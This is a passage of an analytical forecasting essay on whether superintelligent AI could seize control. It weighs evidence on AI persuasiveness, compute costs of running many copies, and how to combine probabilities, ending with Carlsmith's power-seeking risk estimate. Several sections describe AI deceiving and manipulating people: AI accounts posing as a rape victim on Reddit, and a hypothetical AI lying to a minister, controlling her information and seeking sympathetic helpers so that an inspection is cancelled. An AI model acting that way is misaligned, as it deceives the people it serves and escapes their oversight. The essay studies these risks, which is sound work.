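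The same bottleneck keeps costs up. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, against about $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign, but far smaller than one would expect from the low cost of generating text.

### Elections, influence operations and Reddit

Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in politics and found very little, though one might expect to see them by now if AI can outargue world champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI messaging had given Republicans an advantage, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead.

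This is decent evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a modest one, because a four-point polling error with other causes could easily hide a half-point gain for the Republicans. The advertisements are also one-way messages like any others, whereas the experiments that favour AI involve conversations.

The text-message campaign is closer to the experiments. Of the few voters who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, though nobody paid them to. An hour is about four times as long as the typical conversation in the 2026 contests. Tadepalli treats this as a weak result, but it is weak as a share of the electorate, not in how long these voters stayed.

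Tadepalli's other example is foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five campaigns rated above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, before most of the models in the 2026 contests existed. It may also have missed successful covert operations, since investigators are less likely to find those.

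Linch describes a field test with the opposite result. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote for the same kind of discussion at about the 78th percentile. Some of the Zurich accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

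The study was unethical, and Linch thinks that makes it more realistic, because an AI trying to seize power would also lie. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how persuasive current models could be without rules. But people who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so they were already willing to pay attention.

Linch trusts the general impression that real-world effects are small more than the experiments, and rates AI as less persuasive than the median professional. Simon and Tadepalli reach much the same conclusion. They have a good case about mass persuasion by strangers, but it is less clear that it covers the 2028 story, where the AI talks every day to directors and officials who have their own reasons to listen.

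### Is there a ceiling?

The experiments compare AI with people, so they can't show how much more persuasive than people it could become. David Rand, a senior researcher on both 2025 projects, said further work could investigate the upper limit, according to an AFP report in Vanguard.

One argument for a low ceiling on persuasion is that good evidence runs out. Slowing the AI cut its claims from 37 to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims. If the pattern continued upwards, 74 claims would add 2.6 points. But participants were already reading for roughly eight of their 14 minutes, so the AI couldn't double its text, though it could fit more claims into the same length. The slowed version made one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 at full speed. At the slowed version's density, a full-length chat would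 contain about 65 claims, which would add about two points. Short text chats may be fairly close to their limit, unless future AI finds a better method than adding claims.

People also resist persuasion. Natural selection has worked on both human persuasion and suspicion of persuaders for as long as people have lived in groups. It never selected for skill at proving theorems, so AI may have much less room to surpass the best humans in persuasion than in mathematics. Societies adapt too, because people warn one another about new scams, whereas a software flaw remains until somebody fixes it.

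Training an AI to persuade is also difficult, because checking whether it has changed someone's mind takes time and requires a person to answer honestly. This slows learning but doesn't prevent it, since 56,283 conversations were enough to improve a small model's persuasiveness by half. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so an AI company could collect far more training data if it chose to.

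The best argument against a low ceiling on persuasion is the range of human ability. Debaters differ by only a point or two in a short chat about policy, yet a few people have founded religions or talked followers into giving up everything they owned. These people worked over months or years, used friendship and group pressure, and often changed what their followers wanted. A 14-minute experiment could not detect that kind of skill in a human or an AI.

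Long relationships might also let small effects build up. Suppose somebody has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next. The total shift just after each conversation would approach 13 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up in this way. People might lose interest, or they might come to trust the AI and move further each time. Some users have already formed attachments to chatbots strong enough to damage their lives, although these users may be unusually vulnerable.

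### When a little persuasion is enough

In tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, players act out the scenario and have to decide how persuasive AI is at the stage when it outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. One facilitator thinks most players set the level too low, for a reason that has little to do with eloquence.

Imagine a minister whose AI has given excellent advice for a year. She once ignored its warning about a spending bill, and she lost public support when the warning proved right. Now it tells her that a long-serving adviser is working against her. The summary of his recent work, the think-tank report criticising his record and half the letters in her inbox also came from AI. The claim is false, but it is no stranger than several true things the AI has told her, and she has little time to investigate. An average human could have made the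 same argument, but she believes the AI because of its record and because it controls most of what she reads.

Democracies have survived ministers' dependence on experts who exaggerate the importance of their own field, but each of those experts covers a narrow subject, and the minister can ask somebody else. An AI that advises the whole government on everything would also prepare the material that people use to check it. A lot then depends on whether a minister can consult a rival system, and whether that system would expose the first one's lies.

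Another objection is that this is deference to a competent adviser and shouldn't count as persuasion. That is right when testing Altman's prediction, but it makes no difference when judging the 2028 story, because the board cancels the inspection either way.

How much skill an AI needs also depends on how many people it has to convince. Suppose it needs approval from any one of 20 officials, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Raising the chance for each official to 7% increases the overall chance to 77%. If the AI instead needs all five members of a committee and has a 60% chance of convincing each, its overall chance is only 8%. Real officials' decisions aren't independent. One official who spots a manipulation attempt may warn the rest, or a group that shares one AI adviser may all make the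 same mistake.

An AI could also look for people who already agree with it, whom it would need to identify more than persuade. If one user in 100,000 would willingly help, a chatbot with 500 million users would have 5,000 potential helpers. An AI that needed only a few engineers or a sympathetic official could accomplish a lot with that many volunteers.

### A separate forecast for each tier

Linch's tiers are easier to forecast if each one specifies a setting, because AI has plainly passed some of them in text chats but not elsewhere. The probabilities below assume that superintelligence arrives. They are rough judgements from the evidence above, and another forecaster could reasonably put any of the last four 20 points higher or lower.

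| Claim | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats the median person in a short text chat | Nearly 100% | Already true |
| AI beats typical professionals in a short text chat | Nearly 100% | Already true |
| AI beats typical professionals at their own work, including finding an audience | 90% | Attention and access |
| AI matches the best humans in text, in speech and over long relationships | 75% | Trust, and human advantages in person |
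| AI is clearly better than the best humans in several of these settings | 60% | A low ceiling |
| AI gets officials to give up control that they had meant to keep | 35% | Rules, rivals and people who check |

The first five probabilities cannot rise from one claim to the next, because each claim includes the ones above it. They are high because superintelligence by definition beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and persuasion is one of them. They are not higher because persuasion might be an exception, or the best humans might already be so close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve that nothing could be clearly better.

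The last claim doesn't depend on the fifth. Officials could hand control to a merely competent adviser, or refuse it to a brilliant one because the law requires three signatures. So multiplying 60% by 35% would be a mistake. A forecaster should estimate the last claim directly, for named institutions with known procedures.

Altman's prediction has come true for short text chats and is undecided for everything else. Several experiments could change these numbers well before superintelligence arrives. Researchers could repeat the contest with debaters, this time by voice, or have the same people talk to an AI every week for six months. The most useful experiment would be a campaign that randomly assigns voters to a chatbot, a human volunteer or nobody, then compares turnout using public voting records. Turnout doesn't show whether anyone changed their vote, but it measures behaviour rather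 than answers to a questionnaire.

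## Estimating the computing and energy cost of running advanced systems

However persuasive an AI is, it can't talk every day with thousands of directors, regulators and journalists unless its developer can afford to run thousands of copies. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost to run, but the cost of running a model of a given size on given chips can mostly be calculated. A forecaster can therefore work out the conditions under which a million copies would be affordable and judge how likely those conditions are.

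### From chips to workers

For every token, a language model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter (weight) it uses. This gives the basic estimate:

Tokens per second = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation / (2 × active parameters)

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token, which may be a small part of the total. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones.

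A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 30% utilisation. A much larger model, with 10^12 active parameters, needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the chip produces 150 tokens a second. If one worker needs ten tokens a second, the chip runs 15 workers. With its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the chip might draw 1.4 kW, or about 93 watts per worker.

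Ten tokens a second is close to the human thinking speed implied by AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed. "Worker" here means only a stream of text at ten tokens a second, regardless of its quality.

Electricity is a small part of the running cost. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 to $13 billion a year. That is $1.14 to $1.48 for each kilowatt-hour the machines could use, while the electricity itself costs perhaps 10 cents. Each of the 15 workers therefore costs about 12 cents an hour, including about one cent for electricity.

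### Memory and long contexts

The formula counts arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them all. With one user, the rack must read all the weights for every token and produces about 1,150 tokens a second. Serving 870 users together raises the total to about 670,000 tokens a second, because the users share each reading of the weights.

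Running only one copy of a model is extremely wasteful, and a company that can afford to run one at full speed can usually afford to run hundreds. These figures assume that chips reach their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to real tests, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed.

The system keeps a separate working record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and reads it again for every new token. With Kimi K2.6, this record takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so a million tokens would take 35 gigabytes. A rack with 13.4 terabytes of memory has room for about 370 million-token conversations after the weights are loaded. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how long agent sessions can overflow a chip's fast memory, so that operators have to move part of the record to slower storage.

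Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with requests of different lengths. Dividing its estimates by the number of chips gives the middle column below, and the last column also counts the tokens that the model reads.

| Tokens read and written per request | Written per chip per second | Read and written per chip per second |
|---|---|---|
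| 8,000 and 1,000 | 5,900 | 53,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 1,800 | 46,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 150 | 19,000 |

For these chips and 32 billion active parameters, the basic formula gives about 57,000 tokens a second at 30% utilisation. This is very close to the figure in the first row if the forecaster counts both input and output tokens. Even with both counted, the formula overestimates throughput about threefold at the longest length, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it.

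Most of the fortyfold drop in output tokens comes from processing the input. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but a coding agent sends nearly the same text each turn, and its provider can keep the earlier computation in memory instead of repeating it. For a long-running agent, the drop is therefore probably much closer to threefold than fortyfold, as long as the provider has enough memory.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of how many AI agents a system can run at once. The test replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simulated agents until the system becomes too slow. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 system and 1.4 on the older H200. Per megawatt, the figures are 61,400 and 2,600 agents, or about 16 and 385 watts per agent.

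The comparison somewhat favors the newer GB300, because NVIDIA tuned that set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis assembled the H200 set-up. The power figures also cover only the chips and their memory. If everything else doubles the total, a GB300 agent draws about 33 watts.

### A hundred times more reasoning

Users of a reasoning model may see only one of every hundred tokens it produces. A superintelligent system might need to reason at similar length, or to try a hundred approaches and keep the best. The table shows how this changes the original illustration, using the middle of Patel's price range.

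| Assumption changed | Workers per chip | Power per worker | Cost per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 93 W | $0.12 |
| 32 billion active parameters | 470 | 3 W | Under $0.01 |
| Long contexts, three times the work | 5 | 280 W | $0.37 |
| 100 times the reasoning | 0.15 | 9.3 kW | $12 |
| 100 times the reasoning and long contexts | 0.05 | 28 kW | $37 |

The range from top to bottom comes mostly from not knowing how large a superintelligent model would be and how much it would have to think. Uncertainty about chips adds little. In the last row, the cost is lower than many experts' wages, but each worker requires 20 chips.

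Actual prices provide a check on the formula. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the associated input. At those rates, an AI worker that writes ten tokens a second would cost $2.16 an hour with Opus and 43 cents with Kimi. A hundred times more reasoning would raise those figures to $216 and $43. Customers pay more than the formula suggests because they also pay for long inputs, idle chips and the provider's profit.

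### Why prices fall while the best performance gets dearer

Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* reports a similar decline using Artificial Analysis data, with costs falling by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months.

Better chips explain little of the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Even if prices fell only ninefold in a year, smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins would have to explain a factor of six. The fall is measured by comparing models that pass the same benchmark, and a small model trained to do well on that benchmark may be a poor substitute for the expensive model in real work.

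The best available performance is still expensive. Ord points out that over seven years the largest models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. To see how this affected hourly costs, Ord took a METR chart of how AI agents' time horizons grow as spending on a task increases, and marked two points on each model's curve: the "sweet spot", where the cost per hour of human-equivalent work is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

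Costs at the sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time, so each hour of successfully completed work cost about $700.

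Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially, which may slightly overstate the strength of the evidence. The chart covers only a few models from 2025 and earlier, and Ord suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high. He also compared cost with time horizon and had not yet plotted cost against release date, which a claim about a trend over time requires.

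The two trends are compatible, because a company can spend heavily to reach a new level and then find cheaper ways to reach it again. If an ability first costs $350 an hour and its price falls ninefold a year, the price matches the $120 human rate after six months and drops below $20 after 16 months. So Ord is right that practical use will lag behind the headline trend, but at these rates the lag is short compared with the uncertainty in most forecast arrival dates.

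Computing prices can also rise. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported in April 2026 that the hourly rent for a Blackwell chip had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, while AI companies rationed their services. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing only 3.4-fold. When chips are that scarce, their price depends on what the highest bidder can earn with them. A developer could charge $500 for an hour of superintelligent work that costs it $5 in computing.

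### How many copies could run at once?

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The chip in the illustration is about one H100-equivalent, so the number of workers can be calculated directly from a forecast's chip count.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any known AI data centre, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), though Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site now draws more, at 1,037 megawatts. Dividing Colossus 2's power by 93 watts per worker gives 10 million workers, while counting its chips gives 22 million. The chip count is the better guide here because newer chips need only about 630 watts per H100-equivalent.

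Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI as a whole had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier. Another fourfold rise would bring that to 6.8 million by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world total was over 15 million in January, and it would reach about 39 million if it grew 2.6-fold over the year.

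| Assumptions | Colossus 2 | OpenAI, end of 2026 | World, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 22 million | 100 million | 590 million |
| Long contexts | 7.5 million | 34 million | 195 million |
| 100 times the reasoning | 225,000 | 1 million | 5.9 million |
| 100 times the reasoning and long contexts | 75,000 | 340,000 | 2 million |

These numbers are based on using every chip a company has. No company would do that, because it also needs chips for customers, training and research experiments. If OpenAI set aside 6% of its chips, it would have about 20,000 workers under the assumptions in the last row. That would be a very large research staff, but too few to give every official and director in a country an adviser.

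The totals will grow, though perhaps more slowly than before. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. According to a November estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of agents the world's chips could serve grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the amount of arithmetic they could do grew 2.6-fold.

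The difference comes from memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI's index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of text already stored and adds about 1,000 more per request. One GB300 can do as much of this work as eight H200s. Blackwell chips supply about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents but only half of its peak arithmetic capacity.

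A forecaster shouldn't extrapolate the 4.6-fold growth in total agent capacity over several years, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. According to the same index, Nvidia's next system should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, much less than the GB300 improved on its predecessor. In one check with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput.

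### AI 2027's million copies

AI 2027's forecast uses the same approach as this table but also accounts for speed. It projects how many chips the leading company will have, assigns a share to automated research, and estimates how many copies of its AI that share could run and how fast. It estimates that at the end of 2027, 6% of the company's computing power could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

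In a rough reconstruction, a million copies at 500 words a second need about 650 million tokens a second. If a company like OpenAI keeps quadrupling its computing power, it will have about 27 million H100-equivalents by then, and 6% of that is 1.6 million. Each of those H100-equivalents must therefore produce 400 tokens a second. At 30% utilisation, the basic formula gives a model with about 375 billion active parameters, nearly 12 times as many as Kimi K2.6.

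So the claim isn't absurd as arithmetic. Models of that size are ordinary, but the assumption that one could be superintelligent is controversial. AI 2027 bases that assumption on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027, so its low running cost is partly a result of its fast takeoff. If each copy also needed a hundred times as much reasoning, the company could run only 10,000 of them.

It would also be difficult to run each copy at 650 tokens a second, more than twice the 300 of the fastest service tier that NVIDIA lists for the agent test. Chips can serve fewer users at high speed because each time they read the weights, they generate tokens for fewer people. AI 2027 expects specialised inference chips to do most of this work. A company without them might prefer ten million slow copies to a million fast ones, which would suit conversations with the public but make research harder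 to coordinate.

### Energy per question and energy per task

Published figures for the energy use of AI differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because they describe different activities. Google found in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message in 2026 uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

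Queries with long answers or long inputs use much more energy. A 2026 Microsoft Research study, summarised by IntuitionLabs, estimated 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and 3.91 watt-hours for a long reasoning answer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated almost 40 watt-hours for a query with 100,000 tokens of input.

| Activity | Energy | Multiple of a Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 1 |
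| Long reasoning answer | 3.9 Wh | 16 |
| Query with 100,000 tokens of input | Almost 40 Wh | About 160 |
| Median instruction to a coding agent | About 150 Wh | About 600 |

The last row comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who reviewed the history of his own AI agent. Fast Company Middle East reports his result as 150 kilowatt-hours, but 600 times the energy of a chatbot query is about 150 watt-hours. One instruction to an agent like his can start 20 more agents, so it can involve much more work than a chatbot query. The figure also reflects only his usage, and other people may give their agents much smaller jobs.

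Multiplying Google's figure by a million users would badly underestimate the energy needed for a million working agents. But even 150 watt-hours costs only about 1.5 cents, so the price of electricity is unlikely to stop people from using an agent that saves them an hour.

### What the brain can and can't tell us

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 150 watt-hours would power one for seven and a half hours, or about a working day.

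The human brain is good evidence that physics permits human-level thought at very low power. The brains of great physicists also don't seem to need much more power than anyone else's, so much greater ability needn't take much more power. But a brain is made of living cells, and no chip company knows how to build one. A DeepSeek agent running on the GB300 uses about as little power as a brain, something like 16 to 33 watts, but it can't replace a physicist.

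Comparing computation instead of power leaves even more room for error. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does. Most of the plausible answers fell between 10^13 and 10^17. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. On chips like the one in the illustration, at full speed, those figures mean:

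| FLOP per second | Chips per brain | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 14 W |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1.4 kW |
| 10^17 | 100 | 140 kW |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 1.4 GW |

At the low end of the estimates, AI would already be more energy-efficient than the brain, and at the high end one copy would need more power than any existing data centre. The estimates assume that someone has found the right software, which could be the hardest part. An AI might need much less computation than the brain because it doesn't have to control a body, or much more because its methods are cruder. The estimates are also for matching a brain, not for far surpassing the best ones. The brain is therefore most useful as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence must always use a lot of energy.

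### Physics, chips, power and money

The laws of physics are far from limiting the number of copies. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The chip in the illustration uses about 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use several hundred thousand times the minimum.

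The supply of chips is a much nearer limit. A developer that wanted a million AI workers with long contexts and a hundred times the reasoning would need 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had in January 2026. In an interview on the three bottlenecks, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the worst constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. He also expects a severe shortage of memory, which matters especially for agents.

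Those 20 million H100-equivalents would draw nearly 13 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. The five largest sites that Epoch AI lists as planned for 2027 and 2028 total about 9 gigawatts, and they belong to several companies. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40%. Power is still easier to expand than chip production, at least in the United States. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and the record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dylan Patel doesn't expect power to hold American companies back.

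Renting 13 gigawatts would cost about $145 billion a year at the middle of the quoted range. Epoch AI found in June that the investment spending of five big technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations, so they will increasingly have to borrow. Two months later, a study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Lenders would presumably be even more willing to fund superintelligent workers, unless a government intervened or the first results disappointed.

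These limits matter for the earlier claim that, within a year of passing its test, superintelligence will do expert work for under $20 an hour and its developer will have chips for a million copies. If costs fall ninefold in that year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, a system that starts at just under $180 an hour will meet the price limit. The number of copies can grow faster than the stock of chips. If each copy comes to need a sixth of the computing and the developer gets 2.5 times as many chips, a capacity of 67,000 copies grows to a million by the end of the year. By the end of 2026 OpenAI could run about that many on a fifth of its chips, even with long contexts and a hundred times the reasoning.

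The claim would fail if the first superintelligence were a giant, slow system that needed most of its developer's chips to run a few thousand copies. This is quite possible, because companies tend to improve performance by spending as much as they can. The claim would also fail if the large efficiency gains of recent years came mostly from easy improvements that had run out. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, a probability of about 65% seems reasonable for both the cost and the number of copies being as claimed, though another forecaster could defend 45% or 85%.

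## Calculating the joint probability

The 65% estimate for running cost is conditional on superintelligence arriving by 2030, and the persuasion estimates are conditional on it arriving at some point. None of these estimates is conditional on a fast takeoff. A forecaster who wants the probability of the whole 2028 story therefore can't just multiply them by the probabilities of an early date and a fast takeoff. Each estimate has to be conditional on the earlier claims being true, which may change its value.

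### The chain rule

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Superintelligence arrives soon in 500 of them, and in 290 of those 500 takeoff is also fast. The forecaster sets the other 710 aside, counts how many of the 290 have superhuman persuasion, and then counts how many of those have cheap copies. The chain rule is the same procedure written with probabilities:

P(all four) = P(soon) × P(fast, if soon) × P(persuasive, if soon and fast) × P(cheap, if the other three)

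The rule is exact and works with the claims in any order. Multiplying the four separate probabilities gives the right answer only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning some are true wouldn't change the probability of the others.

The probability that all four claims are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, because every future in which all four are true is also a future in which that one is true. Statisticians call this the conjunction rule.

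### How detail makes a story seem likelier

People easily break the conjunction rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.

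Tversky and Kahneman ran a second experiment at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. They asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, and the average was 0.47%, so the extra condition made the event seem more than three times as likely. The students in the first experiment may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, but that kind of misreading can't explain the second result, because nobody saw both versions of the question.

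Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgement raises the second. In the 2028 story, a cancelled inspection seems natural once a million copies are talking to directors every day, so a reader could easily forget to ask how likely the million copies were. A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 has many more causal links like this.

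A detailed story can still be informative. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland should think a suspension of relations somewhat more likely after hearing that an invasion might cause it. But the analyst must then rate a suspension for any reason at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together.

When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on for an imaginary $10 prize, the error rate fell to 56%. They also found that people make the error much less often when they count cases instead of judging probabilities, which is a good reason to think in terms of 1,000 futures.

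### One set of probabilities, several answers

As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving soon, a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, a 50% chance of being superhumanly persuasive and a 60% chance of being cheap to run. The forecaster has worded these claims so that none includes another. If they are also independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%.

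If we know only the four individual probabilities and don't assume independence, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It is 40% if the other three claims are true in every future with a fast takeoff. It is zero if, for example, superintelligence arrives soon only in futures with a slow takeoff. The lower limit is above zero only when the claims' probabilities of being false add up to less than 100%. For example, if four claims each have a 90% probability of being true, their probabilities of being false add up to 40%, so all four must be true in at least 60% of futures.

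Knowing how even two of the claims are related narrows the range of possible joint probabilities. If there is a 29% chance that superintelligence arrives soon and takeoff is fast, the chance that all four claims are true can't be above 29%.

Suppose all four claims depend on one unknown fact, such as whether researchers can easily improve AI software. The forecaster gives this a 50% probability and treats the claims as independent once the answer is known.

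| Claim | Cause present | Cause absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fast | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Persuasive | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Cheap | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| All four | 31.4% | 0.24% | 15.8% |

Each claim's overall probability is the same as before, but the chance of all four has risen from 6% to 15.8%. Nearly all of that 15.8% comes from the futures in which the cause is present. If the forecaster became 70% confident that the cause is present, the joint probability would rise to 22%.

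The chain rule gives the same 15.8% without mentioning the cause:

| Claim | On its own | If the earlier claims are true | Chance of the cause by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Fast | 40% | 58% | 97% |
| Persuasive | 50% | 69% | 98% |
| Cheap | 60% | 79% | 99% |

Each claim that comes true is evidence for the shared cause, which makes the remaining claims more likely. A forecaster who still gives "cheap" 60% after assuming the first three claims are true has ignored that evidence.

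### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known published estimate of this kind, though for a different conclusion. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument concerns AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power. Each premise is given a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

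| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
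| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to above 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises in the report. In an exchange with a critic about the original 5%, he said he was thinking of revising the probability of the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power might be more closely related than he had allowed. Doubling that probability to 80% would bring the product to 10.3%, so a change in this premise alone could have been enough to account for the new estimate.

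Carlsmith's estimate was unstable from the start. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for every premise, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

His 5% can't be used as the probability of the 2028 story, because that estimate covers almost five decades and doesn't require a fast takeoff, and persuasion is only one of several abilities that would satisfy its first premise.

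### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is a way of getting a misleadingly low probability by splitting a claim into many steps. His main complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages using existing beliefs about Trump, without imagining how those beliefs would have changed if Trump had already won the earlier ones.

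Carlsmith acknowledged this danger in the report, along with two others. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the joint probability. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false.

Reluctance to assign high probabilities greatly lowers the joint probability. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any premise can't get a joint probability above about 51% from three premises or 26% from six. To reach 90% with six premises, the average premise needs to be above 98%, and few people are comfortable assigning probabilities that high to all six.

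Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this happened to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of something like 50%. Six steps then give about 1.5% and three steps give 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures.

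The report also had a version with only three premises, to which Soares gave his own numbers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | 77% |

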